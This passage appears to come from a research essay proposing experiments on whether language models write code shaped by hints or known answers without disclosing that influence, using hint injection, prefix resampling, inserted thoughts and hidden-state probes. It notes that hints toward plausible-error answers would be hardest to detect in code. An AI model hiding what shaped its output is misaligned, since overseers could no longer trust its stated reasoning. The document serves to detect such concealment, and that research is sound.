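P(E(C) = h | Q with hint) − P(E(C) = h | Q)

Suppose 10 of 100 programs for the clips question return 96 without a hint, and 40 of 100 return 96 when a professor recommends it. The hint would then account for about 30 of the 40. If none of the 40 programs mentioned the professor, even in a comment, about 30 of them would be leaving out something that affected the answer.

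Young's experiment used the same randomly chosen wrong answer in all six types of hint for a question, so differences between the hints could not come from differences between the answers. Researchers working with programs should do the same, and should also vary how easily an ordinary mistake could produce the wrong answer. A program that omits the halving returns 96, which would look like a simple error. No obvious mistake leads to 83, so a model that followed a hint towards 83 would probably have to write a constant or an odd calculation. If hints towards 96 worked much better, the most effective hints would also be the hardest to detect by reading the code.

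A further step would be to find where in the reasoning the hint takes effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this for prose by taking the opening part of a chain of thought written with a hint, placing it after the same question without the hint, and letting the model continue. The longer the opening part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when there was a hint, which suggests that hints made the models less likely to reconsider.

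The same method would work with code. Researchers could give a model the original question with the first line of a hinted program, then with the first two lines, and so on, having the model complete the program each time and running the result. If many more programs returned 96 once `clips_may = clips_april` was included, that would trace the effect to that line. For reasoning models, researchers would also have to copy over the thinking from the hinted run, since the hint might have affected the answer before the code began.

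Researchers could also insert the influence directly into the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does this with invented thoughts, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of a reply, to test whether the model will report their influence. In the clips question, the inserted thought could be that May's sales probably matched April's. Researchers could then check whether the program used this assumption and whether its comments gave the real source.

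#### Testing whether the answer comes first

A simple test of whether the answer shapes the program would be to replace the question's numbers with placeholders, which *Solver-Like Behavior* used to prevent hard-coding. A model given `N` instead of 48 cannot work out that the answer is 72. If it writes the halving program equally often for both versions, having the answer available probably makes little difference to the program. If it writes constants or the 1.5 program only when given 48, the number must be affecting what it writes, and the answer may be too. Placeholders might encourage more general code, so a fair comparison would also include versions with different numbers.

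A more direct test would use a probe to predict the program's output from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It would need questions with a small set of possible answers, such as the single digits that Chen and colleagues used for their Python programs. Researchers would need to exclude programs that contain the answer and check that the probe did better than one using only the question's length, difficulty and topic. For a reasoning model, they would also need to probe the hidden state at the end of the thinking, just before the code.

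Even a successful probe would show only that the answer was readable from the hidden state. To find out whether the answer influenced the program, researchers would have to change that state, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* did for prose. They could shift it in the direction the probe associates with a different answer and see whether the model writes a program that returns that answer. If the model then dropped a necessary step but otherwise wrote normal-looking code, this would be strong evidence that it can write a program to fit an answer. A negative result would be harder to interpret because, as Han and colleagues point out, a probe that fails to train does not show that the information is absent.
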